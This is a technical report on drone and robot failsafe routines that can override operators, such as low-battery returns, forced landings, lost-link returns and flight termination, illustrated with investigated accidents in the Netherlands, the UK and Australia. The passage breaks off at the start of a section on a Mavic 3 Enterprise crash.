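# Failsafe routines in drones and robots that override the operator

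## What a self-protective failsafe is, and what it means to override an operator

Many drones and robots carry failsafes, which are pre-set actions that a machine takes by itself when it detects a defined fault or limit, such as a nearly empty battery or a lost radio signal. In June 2023, a drone that the Aviation Safety Network's accident database lists under the Dutch police began to land by itself while its pilot wanted it to stay in the air. He could still steer it sideways, but he could not stop the descent, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Unmanned aircraft went missing*.

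A routine like that one is self-protective because it preserves the machine, whether or not it also protects the people underneath. Drones also fly home when the radio signal fails and brake in front of walls, and ground robots cut power to motors that get too hot. Each of these routines can act against what the operator, the person responsible for commanding the machine, wants at that moment. Many let the operator overrule them, but a few do not.

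### How an operator commands a drone

The operator of a drone, whom aviation rules call the remote pilot, uses a two-stick controller or a laptop or tablet that serves as a ground station. A radio link carries the commands to the flight controller, a small onboard computer that reads the drone's sensors and sets the speed of each motor. The software on that computer is the autopilot. PX4 and ArduPilot are two widely used open-source autopilots, while the Chinese manufacturer DJI writes its own. Most remotely driven robots have the same chain of controls, link and onboard computer.

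What a stick movement does depends on the flight mode, the setting that decides whether the pilot's sticks or the autopilot steer the drone. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* describes manual modes that differ in how much the software contributes. In Acro mode, which is for loops and rolls, letting go of the sticks only stops the drone's rotation. In Stabilized mode the drone also levels itself, then drifts on with its momentum. In Position mode, which needs a position fix, it brakes to a stop and holds its spot against the wind. The sticks in that mode set an acceleration over the ground, and the autopilot works out the tilt and thrust needed to produce it. In the autonomous modes the autopilot can do all the flying. Hold keeps the drone hovering, Mission follows a route the operator has uploaded, Land brings the drone down at once, and Return takes it back to a safe place and lands it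 there.

That place is usually the home point, a stored position. The Matrice 400, a large professional drone, records its home point at take-off if the satellite signal is strong enough or the light is good enough (DJI, 2025). The pilot can move the point during the flight.

In most modes, software already interprets the pilot's commands, and this alone does not amount to an override. A failsafe usually works by changing the mode. PX4's failsafes can switch the drone to Hold, Return or Land, which a pilot can also select. The mode changes without the pilot's request, and the sticks then steer the drone only a little or not at all. The pilot normally regains control by selecting another mode. However, PX4 blocks a change to any mode whose requirements are not met, so neither the pilot nor a failsafe can put a drone into Return without a global position estimate.

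### Trigger, action and ending

A failsafe has a trigger (the measured condition that starts it), an action, and a condition that ends it. Betaflight, firmware that hobbyists load onto small racing and acrobatic drones, has a simple one for a lost radio signal. Under the defaults in Betaflight's *Failsafe*, the flight controller holds the last stick positions for 300 milliseconds after the last good data, then centres the sticks and drops the throttle to idle. The pilot regains control at once if the signal returns during that time, but if 1.5 seconds pass without it, the motors stop and the drone falls.

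Pilots can choose an automatic flight home instead of the fall, but the conditions for regaining control are stricter. The signal must stay good for half a second, and the pilot must then push the sticks more than 30 degrees from centre. Betaflight's developers wanted pilots to resume control when it suits them, which may be some time after the link recovers.

The trigger is a measurement, so it may not match the fault it is meant to detect. Some radio receivers can respond to a lost signal by sending the flight controller preset stick values that look normal. The flight controller then detects no fault and its failsafe never starts, so Betaflight's developers advise against that set-up. In ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, an aircraft counts the ground link as lost after ten seconds without a "heartbeat" message from the ground station. These messages test only the link from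 the ground to the aircraft, so an operator's screen may show a lost link while the aircraft still receives heartbeats and flies on.

Failsafes also differ in how they end. With ArduPilot's advanced failsafe, a plane that regains its satellite fix resumes its mission automatically. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a drone with a fault in its satellite receivers resumes what it was doing if the fault clears during the short hover before the failsafe action. Once a return or landing has begun, it continues even if the fault clears, and only the pilot can end it early.

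Failsafe actions fall into three kinds. Some return the machine home or land it. Others make it stop, hover or ignore a command that would take it past a limit. For example, PX4 rejects a command to fly to a point outside its geofence, a boundary stored in software, but it checks only the destination, not the path. The rest shut down or limit part of the machine, from a full motor stop to derating, which reduces the allowed power or speed to keep a part within its limits.

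The same trigger can lead to different actions. In PX4, whoever sets up the drone can choose whether it responds to a geofence breach with a warning, a hover, a return, a landing, a deliberate crash or nothing. Whether a failsafe is self-protective therefore depends on its action, not just its trigger.

### What a failsafe protects

A failsafe may protect the machine, the people nearby or the operator's task. One action often serves more than one of these aims. For example, landing a drone before its battery dies protects both the drone and anyone it might have fallen on. But these aims can conflict.

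In the Dutch case, protecting the drone conflicted with the task, because the pilot needed the drone overhead and the battery routine ended the flight. Betaflight's optional landing mode can protect the drone but endanger people. When the drone loses its signal, the mode keeps the motors turning at a fixed throttle so that the drone sinks gently, which may limit the damage to it. The drone also drifts with the breeze, and Betaflight's developers warn that it could come down on people with its motors running. They discourage the mode, and by default the drone simply drops, which does nothing to protect it. The task can also conflict with people's safety, as in a PX4 mode called Altitude Cruise, in which a drone keeps its tilt after the pilot releases the sticks. An operator can switch off the lost-signal failsafe for that mode. If the signal is then lost, the drone continues on its path with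 nobody able to steer it around obstacles or people.

Flight termination is the opposite of self-protection because it sacrifices the aircraft to protect people. It deliberately ends the flight by stopping the motors or opening a parachute. ArduPilot's ordinary failsafe is, in its developers' words, "oriented around saving the aircraft". They added the advanced failsafe for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules put the safety of a defined block of airspace first. If a plane crosses the boundary, the autopilot pushes every control surface to its limit and cuts the throttle, so that the plane spins into the ground. A second onboard processor does the same if the main one stops communicating with it. Unless the operator has set one parameter to a particular number, the autopilot only reports that it would have terminated the flight. An ordinary geofence turns the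 plane back instead.

PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* describes a less violent form. The autopilot switches off all its controllers and sends preset signals to its outputs, one of which may release a parachute or inflate an airbag. This can't be reversed without restarting the drone. PX4 also has a kill switch that stops the motors immediately, even in flight, but they restart if the pilot flips it back within five seconds. PX4's developers caution that flight termination is not an independent safety system, because it fails if the autopilot itself loses power or crashes. A draft European standard in SIST's *Aerospace series*, which the Slovenian standards institute put to a formal vote in April 2026, sets out performance requirements and test methods for the "means to terminate flight".

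### Override and takeover

People who write about drones use "override" in two opposite senses. Often they mean that the human displaces the machine. PX4's developers explain that a failsafe waits a few seconds before acting so that the user can "override the failsafe", and the Dutch Safety Board, summarising a DJI manual, writes that a pilot "may choose to override" an automatic return. But people can also say that the autopilot overrode the pilot. In this report, "override" means only that the machine's routine displaces the operator's command, and "takeover" means that the operator regains control from a routine that is running.

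A failsafe overrides an operator only if it replaces a command the operator is giving, and some failsafes don't. When the radio link drops, PX4 keeps flying on the last stick position it received until a timer runs out. The failsafe that follows replaces a command that nobody is giving any more, so it doesn't overrule the pilot, even if the pilot wanted the drone to wait where it was.

The pilot often chooses the failsafe's action and threshold before the flight, so the routine may carry out the pilot's earlier instruction even when it conflicts with a later command. That still counts as an override, because the operator's current command is the one that matters.

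### Four steps of conflict

Overrides can be ranked in four steps by how much control they leave to the operator. The last two steps involve a lockout, a state in which the operator cannot cancel the routine. The lockout is partial at step 3 and complete at step 4.

| Step | What the machine does | What the operator can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Reports a limit and changes nothing | Everything | A low-battery message in PX4 |
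| 2. Cancellable action | Starts a routine | Cancel it | An automatic return on the Matrice 400 |
| 3. Partial control | Carries out a routine that the operator cannot cancel | Steer it or change its pace | A forced landing on the Matrice 400 |
| 4. Full lockout | Carries out a routine that the operator cannot cancel | Nothing that alters it | Automatic flight termination in ArduPilot |

One fault can take a pilot up several steps in a single flight. When its battery runs low, the Matrice 400 first shows a prompt with a countdown (step 1). If the pilot does nothing before the countdown ends, the drone starts flying home (step 2). If the pilot cancels the return and flies on, the drone will eventually begin a forced landing, an automatic descent that starts when the battery can support little more than the descent itself.

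In step 2, the pilot can take over only by using the right control. Until a pilot knows which one that is, step 2 is a full lockout. During the hover that precedes most PX4 failsafes, moving the sticks has no effect and the pilot has to switch modes. On the Matrice 400, the pilot presses the return button or the pause button, while in Betaflight the pilot pushes the sticks to end the automatic flight home. According to an older edition of the PX4 guide to flight modes, moving the sticks ended a multicopter's autonomous flight by default, except during a critical battery failsafe. A pilot who had learned on ordinary flights to grab the sticks would have found that this didn't work in an emergency.

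The scale of conflict measures how much control the operator has left, not how drastic the action is. PX4 ranks its failsafe actions by severity, with a warning near the bottom and flight termination at the top, and a gentle landing ranks well below a motor stop. But a gentle landing that the pilot cannot cancel ranks higher on this scale than a motor stop that the pilot commanded. A pilot who uses the kill switch may lose the drone, but there is no conflict because the drone is following the pilot's command.

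A lockout may also apply to one control and leave another working. In Position mode and the autonomous modes, PX4 ignores the ordinary switch for stopping the motors while the drone is in the air, which guards against accidental use, but the separate kill switch still works. The DJI Matrice 400 is stricter. Its stick command for stopping the motors works in flight only after the flight controller has detected a critical error, so a pilot who sees a danger the controller has not detected cannot stop the motors with that command.

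## Low-battery return and forced landing

A multicopter falls if its battery goes flat in the air, so manufacturers build in a low-battery return and a forced landing. When each routine should start depends on how much charge remains and how much the rest of the flight will use. Both figures are estimates, and accidents have followed when the drone or the pilot got one of them wrong.

### How a drone measures its charge

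Voltage is a poor guide to the charge left in a lithium battery because it does not fall steadily as the battery empties. A "smart" battery therefore contains a management system that adds up the current flowing in and out and reports the remaining charge as a percentage, called the state of charge. The drone compares that percentage with its trigger levels. *DJI Matrice 210* (2019), a crash report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes this arrangement in a DJI professional drone. The Matrice 210 also monitored voltage as a back-up, and would fly home or land if the voltage became critically low, regardless of the percentage.

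How long a drone can keep flying depends on more than its battery percentage, so PX4 estimates the remaining time by multiplying the state of charge by the battery's capacity and dividing by the average current. A 5 amp-hour battery at 40 per cent holds 2 amp-hours, which lasts six minutes if the motors draw 20 amps on average. The average starts from a typical value entered by whoever sets up the drone, so a wrong entry skews the estimate early in the flight. Some smart batteries report the remaining time themselves.

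### DJI's return and forced landing

The DJI (2025) manual for the Matrice 4 series describes the low-battery sequence in almost the same words that DJI uses for the larger Matrice 400. When the battery has only enough charge to reach the home point, the pilot sees a prompt with a countdown. The drone then starts a return, which the pilot can cancel, and later a forced landing, which the pilot cannot. On the older Mavic 2 Enterprise, the pilot had ten seconds to answer the prompt, according to the Dutch Safety Board. That drone calculated its battery warning levels from its current height and distance from the home point, although the pilot could replace them with a fixed percentage.

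The flight home can use more charge than the pilot expects. With the return set to "optimal" and in good light, a Matrice 4 takes the shortest path it can find. With the "preset" option, or in poor light, a drone more than 50 m from home first climbs to the return height, 100 m by default, if it is below it. The wind may be different at that height, and DJI warns that the drone cannot calculate its battery use accurately when the return height is far from its present height. A strong enough wind can prevent it from getting home. The pilot can speed up the return by pushing the stick forward, but this drains the battery faster. On arrival, if the ground looks unsuitable for landing, the drone hovers until the pilot confirms, which uses more charge when there may be little left.

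A pilot can take over during the return by pressing the return or pause button, or by pulling the pitch stick (the one for forward and backward flight) all the way back until the drone brakes and hovers. The buttons work only while the radio link is good. Unless a pilot takes over, the sticks control only the drone's speed, not its height, heading or sideways movement.

A pilot who cancels the return can still be overridden later by the forced landing. This landing starts when the battery can support little more than the descent, so a drone hovering at 100 m will start down with more charge left than one hovering at 20 m. A pilot who has learned from low flights to expect the landing at a certain percentage may be surprised when it starts at a higher percentage on a high flight.

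The return button doesn't work during a forced landing. Pilots can still control the drone's direction and speed of descent, and DJI tells them to use this control to reach a suitable landing place as soon as possible. It also tells them not to keep pushing the throttle up, because the drone will crash when the battery is empty. This warning suggests that pilots may be able to delay the landing for a while by holding the throttle up.

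### PX4's battery levels and return-time calculation

PX4 has three charge levels, called warn, failsafe and emergency, in descending order. Whoever sets up the drone chooses the percentages and the action. The mildest option is only a warning, and another is to land at the failsafe level. PX4's developers recommend a return at the failsafe level and a landing at the emergency level, with an additional return trigger that accounts for distance. The development version also offers flight termination at the emergency level. The developers suggest this for drones with a parachute, which can bring a drone down under control even when its battery is empty.

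Skydio, an American drone maker, gives typical default levels of 15, 7 and 5 per cent of full charge in its *Supported MAVLink Parameters*. The list uses PX4's names for the three levels and marks them all as read-only. The same software can therefore let one operator set the levels but restrict another to those the manufacturer has fixed.

Triggering a return at a fixed battery level does not account for the drone's distance from home. For example, a drone that can fly for 30 minutes on a full battery has 126 seconds left at 7 per cent. If it flies at 10 metres per second and takes a minute to descend, it needs 80 seconds to return and land from 200 m away. From 1,500 m away it needs 210 seconds, so a return that starts at 7 per cent starts too late.

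PX4's distance-aware return is meant to solve this. The autopilot keeps estimating how long the return would take along the path it would actually fly, including the climb, the descent and the landing. It then adds a safety allowance. PX4's *RtlTimeEstimate (UORB message)*, which documents the message that carries this estimate inside the autopilot, gives the sum as "factor*t + margin". The return starts when

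remaining flight time ≤ factor × estimated return time + margin

The operator can set both the factor and the margin. If the drone carries several batteries, PX4 uses the one with the least time left. The table shows the calculation for the same two distances, with a factor of 1.1 and a margin of 60 seconds. These values are illustrative, not PX4's defaults. For simplicity, the drone is already at its return height.

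| | 1,500 m from home | 200 m from home |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home at 10 m/s | 150 s | 20 s |
| Descent and landing | 60 s | 60 s |
| Estimated return time | 210 s | 80 s |
| Return starts when this much flight time remains | 291 s | 148 s |
| Actual return time into a 5 m/s headwind | 360 s | 100 s |
| Result if the estimate ignored the wind | 69 s short | 48 s to spare |

The distant drone turns back almost two and a half minutes of battery time earlier than the near one, as it should. But the last two rows show how much depends on the estimate of the trip home. A 5 m/s headwind halves the drone's speed over the ground, so 1,500 m takes 300 seconds instead of 150. If the estimate ignored the wind, the drone would start home with 291 seconds of power for a trip that takes 360, including a 60-second descent. If, to avoid falling, it began to descend with 60 seconds left, it would have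 covered 1,155 m and would land 345 m from home, on whatever was there.

With these settings, the allowance covers a headwind of about 3.5 m/s from 1,500 m and more than 7 m/s from 200 m. Most of the allowance at 200 m comes from the fixed margin, which doesn't grow with distance as the delay from a headwind does. An operator who flies far from home in wind therefore has to raise the factor, which also brings the drone home sooner on calm days and shortens its useful flying time.

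Once the return has begun, PX4 does not cancel it if the estimate improves on the way back, which prevents the drone from repeatedly reversing direction near the threshold. A pilot who thinks the drone turned back too early has to take over. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, moving the sticks quickly does this on a multicopter by default, unless the active failsafe prevents it. At the default setting, moving a stick through half its travel in half a second is enough, but holding it still does not count, however far over it is.

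The distance-aware return can also fail to start. It needs an estimate of remaining flight time, which PX4 cannot calculate if the battery's capacity is left unset, as it is by default. Some batteries with their own electronics also don't send the data needed for the estimate. The return also won't start without a valid home point or position estimate, or with some return settings that follow the uploaded mission route. PX4 gives no warning in any of these cases, so the operator may not realize that only the fixed levels protect the drone.

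With one optional setting, PX4 compares the time needed to get home, plus an allowance, with the remaining battery time. If home is too far, the drone goes to the closest rally point, an alternative landing place that the operator has stored in advance. If the operator has stored none, or none is closer than home, PX4 sends the drone towards home anyway, even though it may not get there.

### The Dutch losses of 2023

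On 30 June 2023, the pilot was using the Dutch police drone, a Mavic 2 Enterprise, to help detect offences. He had set the low-battery warning to 30 per cent himself. When the charge dropped below that level, the controller issued a message to land. He felt pressure to finish the task and ignored the message, leaving the drone hovering.

Moments later the drone calculated that it had reached the minimum charge for a safe return, and it started for home. The pilot cancelled the return. The Dutch Safety Board records that he knew the drone might no longer reach its home point and that he might have to land it somewhere else. He understood the routine and accepted a worse landing in exchange for more time overhead.

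The operator had less time than he expected. The controller showed a "critically low battery" message and the forced landing began. He steered the sinking drone towards an alternative landing site but had to turn away because of traffic on a nearby road. He then flew it over several trees towards an open field, where the connection failed, and nobody has found the drone.

The Board did not establish whether the battery died or something blocked the signal. Either way, the forced landing did not save the drone, but it let the pilot keep steering, which he needed to do to keep the drone away from the road. The low-battery return would probably have saved the drone, but the pilot was allowed to cancel it.

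In the illustrative figures for PX4, the drone 1,500 m out starts home with 291 seconds of power left and needs 210 to get there. A pilot who cancels the return therefore has 81 seconds to resume it. After that, the drone can't get home even in still air. It can hover for a couple of minutes more before it has to come down, and the picture on the screen looks the same during that time, but the only choice left is where to land.

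The same operator lost a similar drone in much the same way on 29 August 2023. The Board did not investigate that loss further because the two events were so similar. Two losses in two months suggest that the cause was not one pilot's lapse. The operator's advice to others also suggests this. In it, the operator warns about the pressure to keep flying when, for example, the team has run out of full batteries, and tells pilots who choose to fly on to expect a forced landing and think about an alternative landing place beforehand. The Board adds that a pilot can steer the drone only to a limited extent during a forced landing.

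### A landing set for 20 per cent

Unlike the Dutch pilot, an American pilot inspecting a power line did not know what the drone would do next. The pilot sent an account to NASA, which collects confidential reports from people in aviation. CHIRP, a British programme that does the same, reprinted it with comments in *Fatigue and Stress (A NASA Report)*.

The pilot had flown the drone backwards along the line and finished the inspection with 32 per cent of the battery left. The drone had turned on its axis during the flight, and the pilot was now mistaken about which way it was facing. When the pilot first tried to fly it home, it went in an unexpected direction and the pilot lost sight of it. It was 400 feet up and clear of obstacles, so the pilot tried to bring it back by watching the distance-from-home figure on the controller.

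The drone began to descend at 20 per cent battery, because that was its minimum setting. The pilot didn't realise this and pressed the return button, but the drone kept descending and hit a tree about 1,700 feet (520 m) from the launch point.

CHIRP's reviewers thought the main mistakes were made before take-off. They said the pilot should have seen in training and in the pre-flight checks that the drone would land at 20 per cent battery, and that a company that used that setting as standard should have put it in its operations manual. They thought a second crew member might have made a big difference, and they praised the use of the distance figure as a back-up.

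The setting was also partly at fault. Nobody named the type of drone, so its endurance is unknown, but a drone with a 30-minute battery has about six minutes left at 20 per cent, and flying the 520 m home at 10 m/s takes less than one. If this drone was at all typical, it landed in a tree with enough charge to get home several times over. A landing triggered at a fixed percentage does not depend on distance, and this one skipped the return flight, the one action that would have helped a pilot who could not see the drone. PX4's option to land at the failsafe level has the same drawback. It suits a drone that works close to its operator over open ground, but not one on the far side of a row of trees.

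### False charge readings in the Matrice 210

In both of those cases the battery reading was accurate enough, and the problem was how the pilot interpreted it or how the drone was set to respond to it. The Matrice 210 accidents of 2018 happened because the reading itself was wrong.

On 4 September 2018, an emergency-services crew was flying a Matrice 210 inside a cordon at Tilbury Docks in Essex, on the third flight of the day, with new and apparently full batteries. After six and a half minutes, with the drone about 20 m up, the pilot saw a battery error on the controller and pressed the home button, but the drone did not appear to respond. A few seconds later the motors stopped and the drone fell onto a road inside the cordon. Nobody was there.

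The drone's flight data showed that both batteries had started the flight at 22.5 volts while indicating 100 per cent, which normally corresponds to 26.3 volts. Nine seconds before the power failed, both had dropped to about 18 volts but still indicated 77 per cent. The drone detected the low voltage at that point and began an automatic landing three seconds later. The power failed about six seconds into the landing, with the drone still 20 m up.

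A similar accident had happened on 18 July over a farmer's field near Keith in Aberdeenshire. The AAIB describes it in *DJI Matrice 210 RTK* (2019), relying on DJI's analysis because someone had deleted the flight data before the investigators asked for it. Five and a half minutes into the flight, at about 60 m, abnormally low voltage triggered an automatic landing. Seventeen seconds later, at about 25 m, the drone stopped recording data and its motors cut out. At its descent rate of roughly 2 m/s, it would have needed about twelve more seconds to land. Two more Matrice 210s crashed in the UK that year after the same sequence of false reading, low voltage and loss of power.

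The failsafe did not cut short a flight that could have continued in any of these accidents. The charge-based return should have started minutes earlier, but it never started because the batteries still showed plenty of charge. The voltage back-up correctly detected low voltage, but too late to get the drone down. The AAIB concluded that DJI had set the low-voltage trigger too low. A trigger that leaves 17 seconds of power might be enough for a drone at 20 m, but it is of little use at 60 m.

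DJI traced the false readings to storage. A battery on a shelf can generate a tiny voltage, which its charge-counting software wrongly records as a small current, called a "ghost" current by investigators. Over a long enough period, the software adds this up into charge that the battery doesn't have. Charging then stops when the count reaches 100 per cent, before the cells are full. The software had a correction for this, based on the battery's voltage at rest, but the battery manufacturer supplied it switched off because some other types of cell need it off. DJI knew this but left it off because it expected the ghost current to be too small to matter. In some batteries the current was larger than expected, though still within the design tolerance.

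DJI's first fix, in August 2018, was new battery firmware that switched the correction on. The update checked an internal marker to confirm that it had installed, but on some batteries the marker never appeared even though the installation had worked. The batteries that failed at Tilbury in September were running this version. In November DJI released firmware that forced the correction on in every battery of the two affected types.

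It also changed the drone. From November the flight controller made its own estimate of the charge and compared it with the battery's figure at the points where a return or landing might start. If they differed by more than 10 per cent, the drone would fly home or land. Unlike the original routine, which started when the charge was low, this one can start when the battery is nearly full. It will sometimes end a flight that could safely have continued, but landing early is reasonable when the charge reading may be wrong.

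Getting the fix to operators was harder. Each pair of batteries had to be updated separately while in the drone, and the user manual did not mention that batteries had firmware. One of the two apps that pilots used could not display the battery's firmware version. Both apps had a warning for outdated batteries, but a pilot who tapped quickly through to the flight screen would not see it. Someone with six sets of batteries could update one, see that everything looked current and fly on the other five without updating them.

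On 26 October 2018, before the updates were widely installed, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) suspended permissions for the Matrice 200 series that were based on an operational safety case, the document an operator uses to justify riskier flights. It lifted some of these restrictions in November, and later that month it made the rest depend on whether the operator had installed the new firmware.

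The fix seems to have cured the fault. Between January and March 2019, the AAIB investigated seven more Matrice 210s that fell to the ground in the UK, and it linked none of them to the false charge readings. Some had failed motors or motor controllers, which no battery routine can help with. The AAIB advised against flying over people and suggested considering a parachute.

In 2018 the drones overestimated their charge and flew for too long, but the opposite error has also brought down a Matrice 210. On 20 December 2017, one lost power when its system calculated that the battery was too low. DJI could not explain the odd behaviour of one of the batteries, but it already knew of a firmware fault that could make the system disregard the true charge and cut the motors, even with charge to spare. It released a correction nine days later. Cutting the power to protect a battery is a harsher response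 than a forced landing, because the pilot can no longer steer.

### An unexplained landing in Worcester

*DJI Phantom 4* (AAIB, 2019) describes a forced landing that, by the pilot's account, came without warning. On 17 June 2018, he was surveying a built-up part of Worcester with a DJI Phantom 4 Pro. The drone took off for its third flight of the day with 51 per cent charge and an indicated 13 minutes and 17 seconds of flying time. After a few uneventful minutes, the flight mode on the controller changed from "gps" to "landing" without any input from him. He received messages that obstacle sensing would switch off during landing and that, because the drone was so close to home, a return command would now start an automatic landing.

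The drone hovered instead of landing. The pilot changed flight mode, selected return to home, restarted the app, and finally replaced the screen attached to his controller with another device, but nothing worked. About six and a half minutes into the flight, with the battery indicator at 11 per cent, the drone began to descend. It struck the side of a building and fell 30 feet onto a flat roof.

DJI attributed the accident to a "critical low battery landing" and ruled out the charge-reading fault that affected Matrice batteries. The AAIB accepted that a nearly empty battery might explain the final descent, since the Phantom's critical battery warning comes on at about 10 per cent. A nearly empty battery doesn't explain why "landing" appeared several minutes earlier, and the pilot said he never saw the low-battery warning that the user manual had led him to expect.

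The battery gauge is also puzzling. The indicated flying time fell from 13 minutes and 17 seconds to 2 minutes and 51 seconds in the about six and a half minutes of flight before the descent began. A faulty battery or a poor estimate might explain this, but the pilot later recharged the same battery and flew it several times in a new drone without trouble. DJI could not examine the battery because the drone reached the company without it.

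If the pilot's account is right, he had no control over the Worcester drone at all, which would make this a full lockout. DJI's forced landing is supposed to leave the pilot able to steer, and with horizontal control he might have moved the drone clear of the building. The AAIB could not establish why the drone did not respond to him.

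## Return to home after a lost radio link

A drone that loses its radio link usually flies home, as it does when its battery is low. At first the return overrides nothing, because no commands are arriving. A conflict arises later if the drone heads somewhere the pilot did not intend or if the link recovers while the drone is still flying itself.

### Detecting the loss

The failsafe starts when a timer, which restarts with every valid signal, runs out. DJI sets the limit at three seconds for a drone flown with a remote controller and 20 seconds for one flown over Wi-Fi. A short limit matters most in manual flight, where the drone may still be following the last stick position. With a three-second limit, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 45 m before the failsafe starts.

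However, with a short time limit, even brief dropouts trigger failsafes. The hover before a PX4 failsafe gives the controller time to reconnect, and the developers suggest a longer hover on long-range flights, where the link may drop and return.

Most planes cannot hover, so ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* has them circle instead once a first time limit expires, because a change of orientation may help them regain the signal. If the signal has not returned when a second limit expires, the plane flies back to its launch point. Ian, a user of ArduPilot's forum, gave the two limits as 1.5 and 20 seconds.

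Many drones have one link to a hand controller and another to a ground station, and either can fail alone. PX4 times them separately and, if both fail, takes the more severe of the two links' failsafe actions. A link can also fail in only one direction. ArduPilot can optionally treat the ground link as lost when the telemetry radio reports that the ground station has stopped receiving the aircraft's messages. On DJI's Mini 2, a small consumer drone, if the video fails while the controller can still steer the drone, a prompt lets the pilot choose whether to return it home.

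As with Betaflight, the receiver can hide the lost link from the autopilot. Some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions, according to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*. Others can send a preset command that selects the return mode when the signal fails. ArduPilot's developers warn against relying on this because the autopilot treats the preset as the pilot's command. In their example, a plane with hover motors is low on battery and far from home, and has begun an emergency vertical landing. As it descends, it drops out of radio range, the receiver's preset cancels the landing, and the plane crashes.

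### The flight home

Operators can often choose another response. They can set the Mini 2 to land or hover, or an ArduPilot multicopter to continue its uploaded mission. PX4 has a setting that puts the drone into an ordinary hover with no alarm, for crews who fly several drones from one ground station and expect dropouts.

A drone set to return home after losing its radio link usually waits, climbs to a set height, flies to the home point and lands. A DJI manual quoted by DJI Wanda, an administrator on the company's forum, describes a drone that hovers for ten seconds and then flies back along its outward route. Retracing the route is cautious because the drone has already flown it without hitting anything. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, the default is instead the shortest horizontal route to the home point, or to a rally point if one is closer.

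The default return height ranges from 15 m for multicopters in ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* to 60 m in PX4 and 100 m on DJI's Matrice 4. A drone returning at 15 m will clear a house but may hit a tall tree, while one climbing to 100 m may hit something overhead. PX4 can optionally lower the return height near the landing place, using an imaginary cone with its point on the ground. With a 45-degree cone, a low-flying drone 20 m from home climbs to about 20 m instead of 60 m.

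The latest development version of PX4 also plans the route around geofences. If it can't find such a route, the drone flies straight to its destination, and crossing a geofence still triggers the configured response. An operator who has set that response to flight termination could lose the drone on its way home.

A lost-link return depends on a home point and a return height stored earlier. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)* explains that a plane first sets its home position when it acquires a satellite fix, so the pilot should wait for the fix before arming the motors. A plane that takes off before then may store a point along its flight path as home. By the time the return uses the stored values, the pilot may have no working link to correct them with.

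### Ballina: a home point in the Coral Sea

On 27 September 2016, a pilot was test-flying a Vapor 55, a 25 kg helicopter drone, at Lighthouse Beach in Ballina, New South Wales. After about seven minutes of manual flight, the data link failed while the drone was at 124 feet (38 m). Thirty seconds later, the drone switched to its "home" mode and set off at an altitude of 154 feet for its stored home position, which was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km to the north. It did not respond to the pilot's control inputs, and the pilot lost sight of it. An extensive search did not find the drone.

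In *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the error to a map. The pilot had copied a Google Earth picture of the beach to the ground station, then entered the latitude and longitude of two reference points so that the software could match the picture to the ground. The north-western point was correct, but the south-eastern point had a latitude in the northern hemisphere, the ground station's default.

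The software therefore stretched the picture across the equator. The pilot then dragged the icons for the home point and waypoints onto the picture, so all of them got wrong coordinates. The home point's latitude, 17.2° south, is about a fifth of the way from Ballina, at 28.8° south, to 28.8° north. If the pilot typed the right digits but the wrong hemisphere, the home icon was about a fifth of the way down the picture between the two reference points.

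Four of the drone's waypoints were wrongly set in the northern hemisphere, although the pilot reported that they and an observer had checked each waypoint's latitude, longitude, altitude and height before the flight. The error had no effect while the link worked. The drone took its start position from its own satellite receiver, and the pilot flew by hand, so it never headed for those waypoints.

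The ground station had a "flight plan" tab showing the mission's total distance and time, which could have alerted the pilot, but the operator's pre-flight procedures did not include checking it. The manufacturer pointed out that its flight manual included an instruction to verify the flight plan and the home waypoint for lost communication. The operator replied that the manual did not explain how to do this or mention the northern default. That default could not be changed, and the manufacturer thought changing it might cause problems with pre-flight checks.

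Software could also have caught the mistake and rejected the plan before take-off by checking whether the drone could reach its home point. The Vapor 55 can fly for an hour at most, and the system had both its true start position and a home position 1,200 km away.

It is less clear why the pilot could not stop the drone. In home mode, the Vapor ignores the joystick until the pilot gives a "manual" command in the ground station's software. The manufacturer said the pilot should have used that command or "hold". The pilot said they had tried "hold", as trained, but the ATSB found no record of this in the ground station's data. If the link was still down, no command could have reached the drone, but if it had recovered, the right command might have stopped the flight.

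The ATSB's account also gives two different delays between the loss of the link and the start of home mode. The telemetry shows 30 seconds, but the ATSB writes that the drone began homing after two seconds, its design delay in manual flight. The design delay in automatic flight was ten seconds. The ATSB does not reconcile the figures, and it could not find out why the link failed.

The return function worked as designed and flew the drone towards the stored point. The ATSB noted that the drone would have done the same if the pilot had selected "home" with a good link. The operator later added checks of data entry and flight plans to its pre-launch lists and said it would look into fitting separate tracking devices.

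### Henley: no home point at all

A police drone flown near Henley-on-Thames on 3 April 2021 had no home point, whereas the Vapor had a wrong one. The BBC's *Thames Valley Police officer lost control of drone, report finds* identifies the force. The half-kilogram Parrot Anafi USA was hovering over a quarry at night to help with a search. Mist made its light harder to see and the pilot was no longer sure which way it was facing, so he pressed the return button. Instead of returning to the take-off point, the drone flew north until it was out of sight, and the controller's screen went black.

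The pilot took off 37 seconds after switching the drone on, and the drone never acquired a satellite signal. According to the AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021), it therefore had no record of its take-off position and could not return home. Parrot's analysis of the flight log showed that the pilot selected return to home five times, first after three minutes and 53 seconds. The connection failed exactly two minutes after that first attempt. The drone then drifted on the wind and landed automatically, and it was found undamaged the next day in a playground about 5 km away.

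Return to home misled this pilot. The drone would still have responded to the sticks during those two minutes, but the log contains no manual input after he first selected a return. He saw the drone again as it drifted north, and the AAIB thought he might have had a chance then to fly it back by hand. Without a return button, he would presumably have kept trying to steer.

According to Parrot, the controller's app should have warned the pilot that there was no satellite signal. He had about three and a half hours of total flying experience and had not met his force's rule on recent practice. The force changed its in-flight checklist so that pilots confirm that the drone has locked its home point and, if there is time, test the return function. Testing the function is a better safeguard than a warning alone, because the pilot then knows whether it works on that flight.

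### A climb into power lines

A drone with a correct home point can still hit something as it climbs. On 26 November 2024, a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise began to behave erratically while flying an automated mapping route at Elmbridge in Surrey. It did not respond to the pilot's return command, and the pilot guided it over a field, where it came down.

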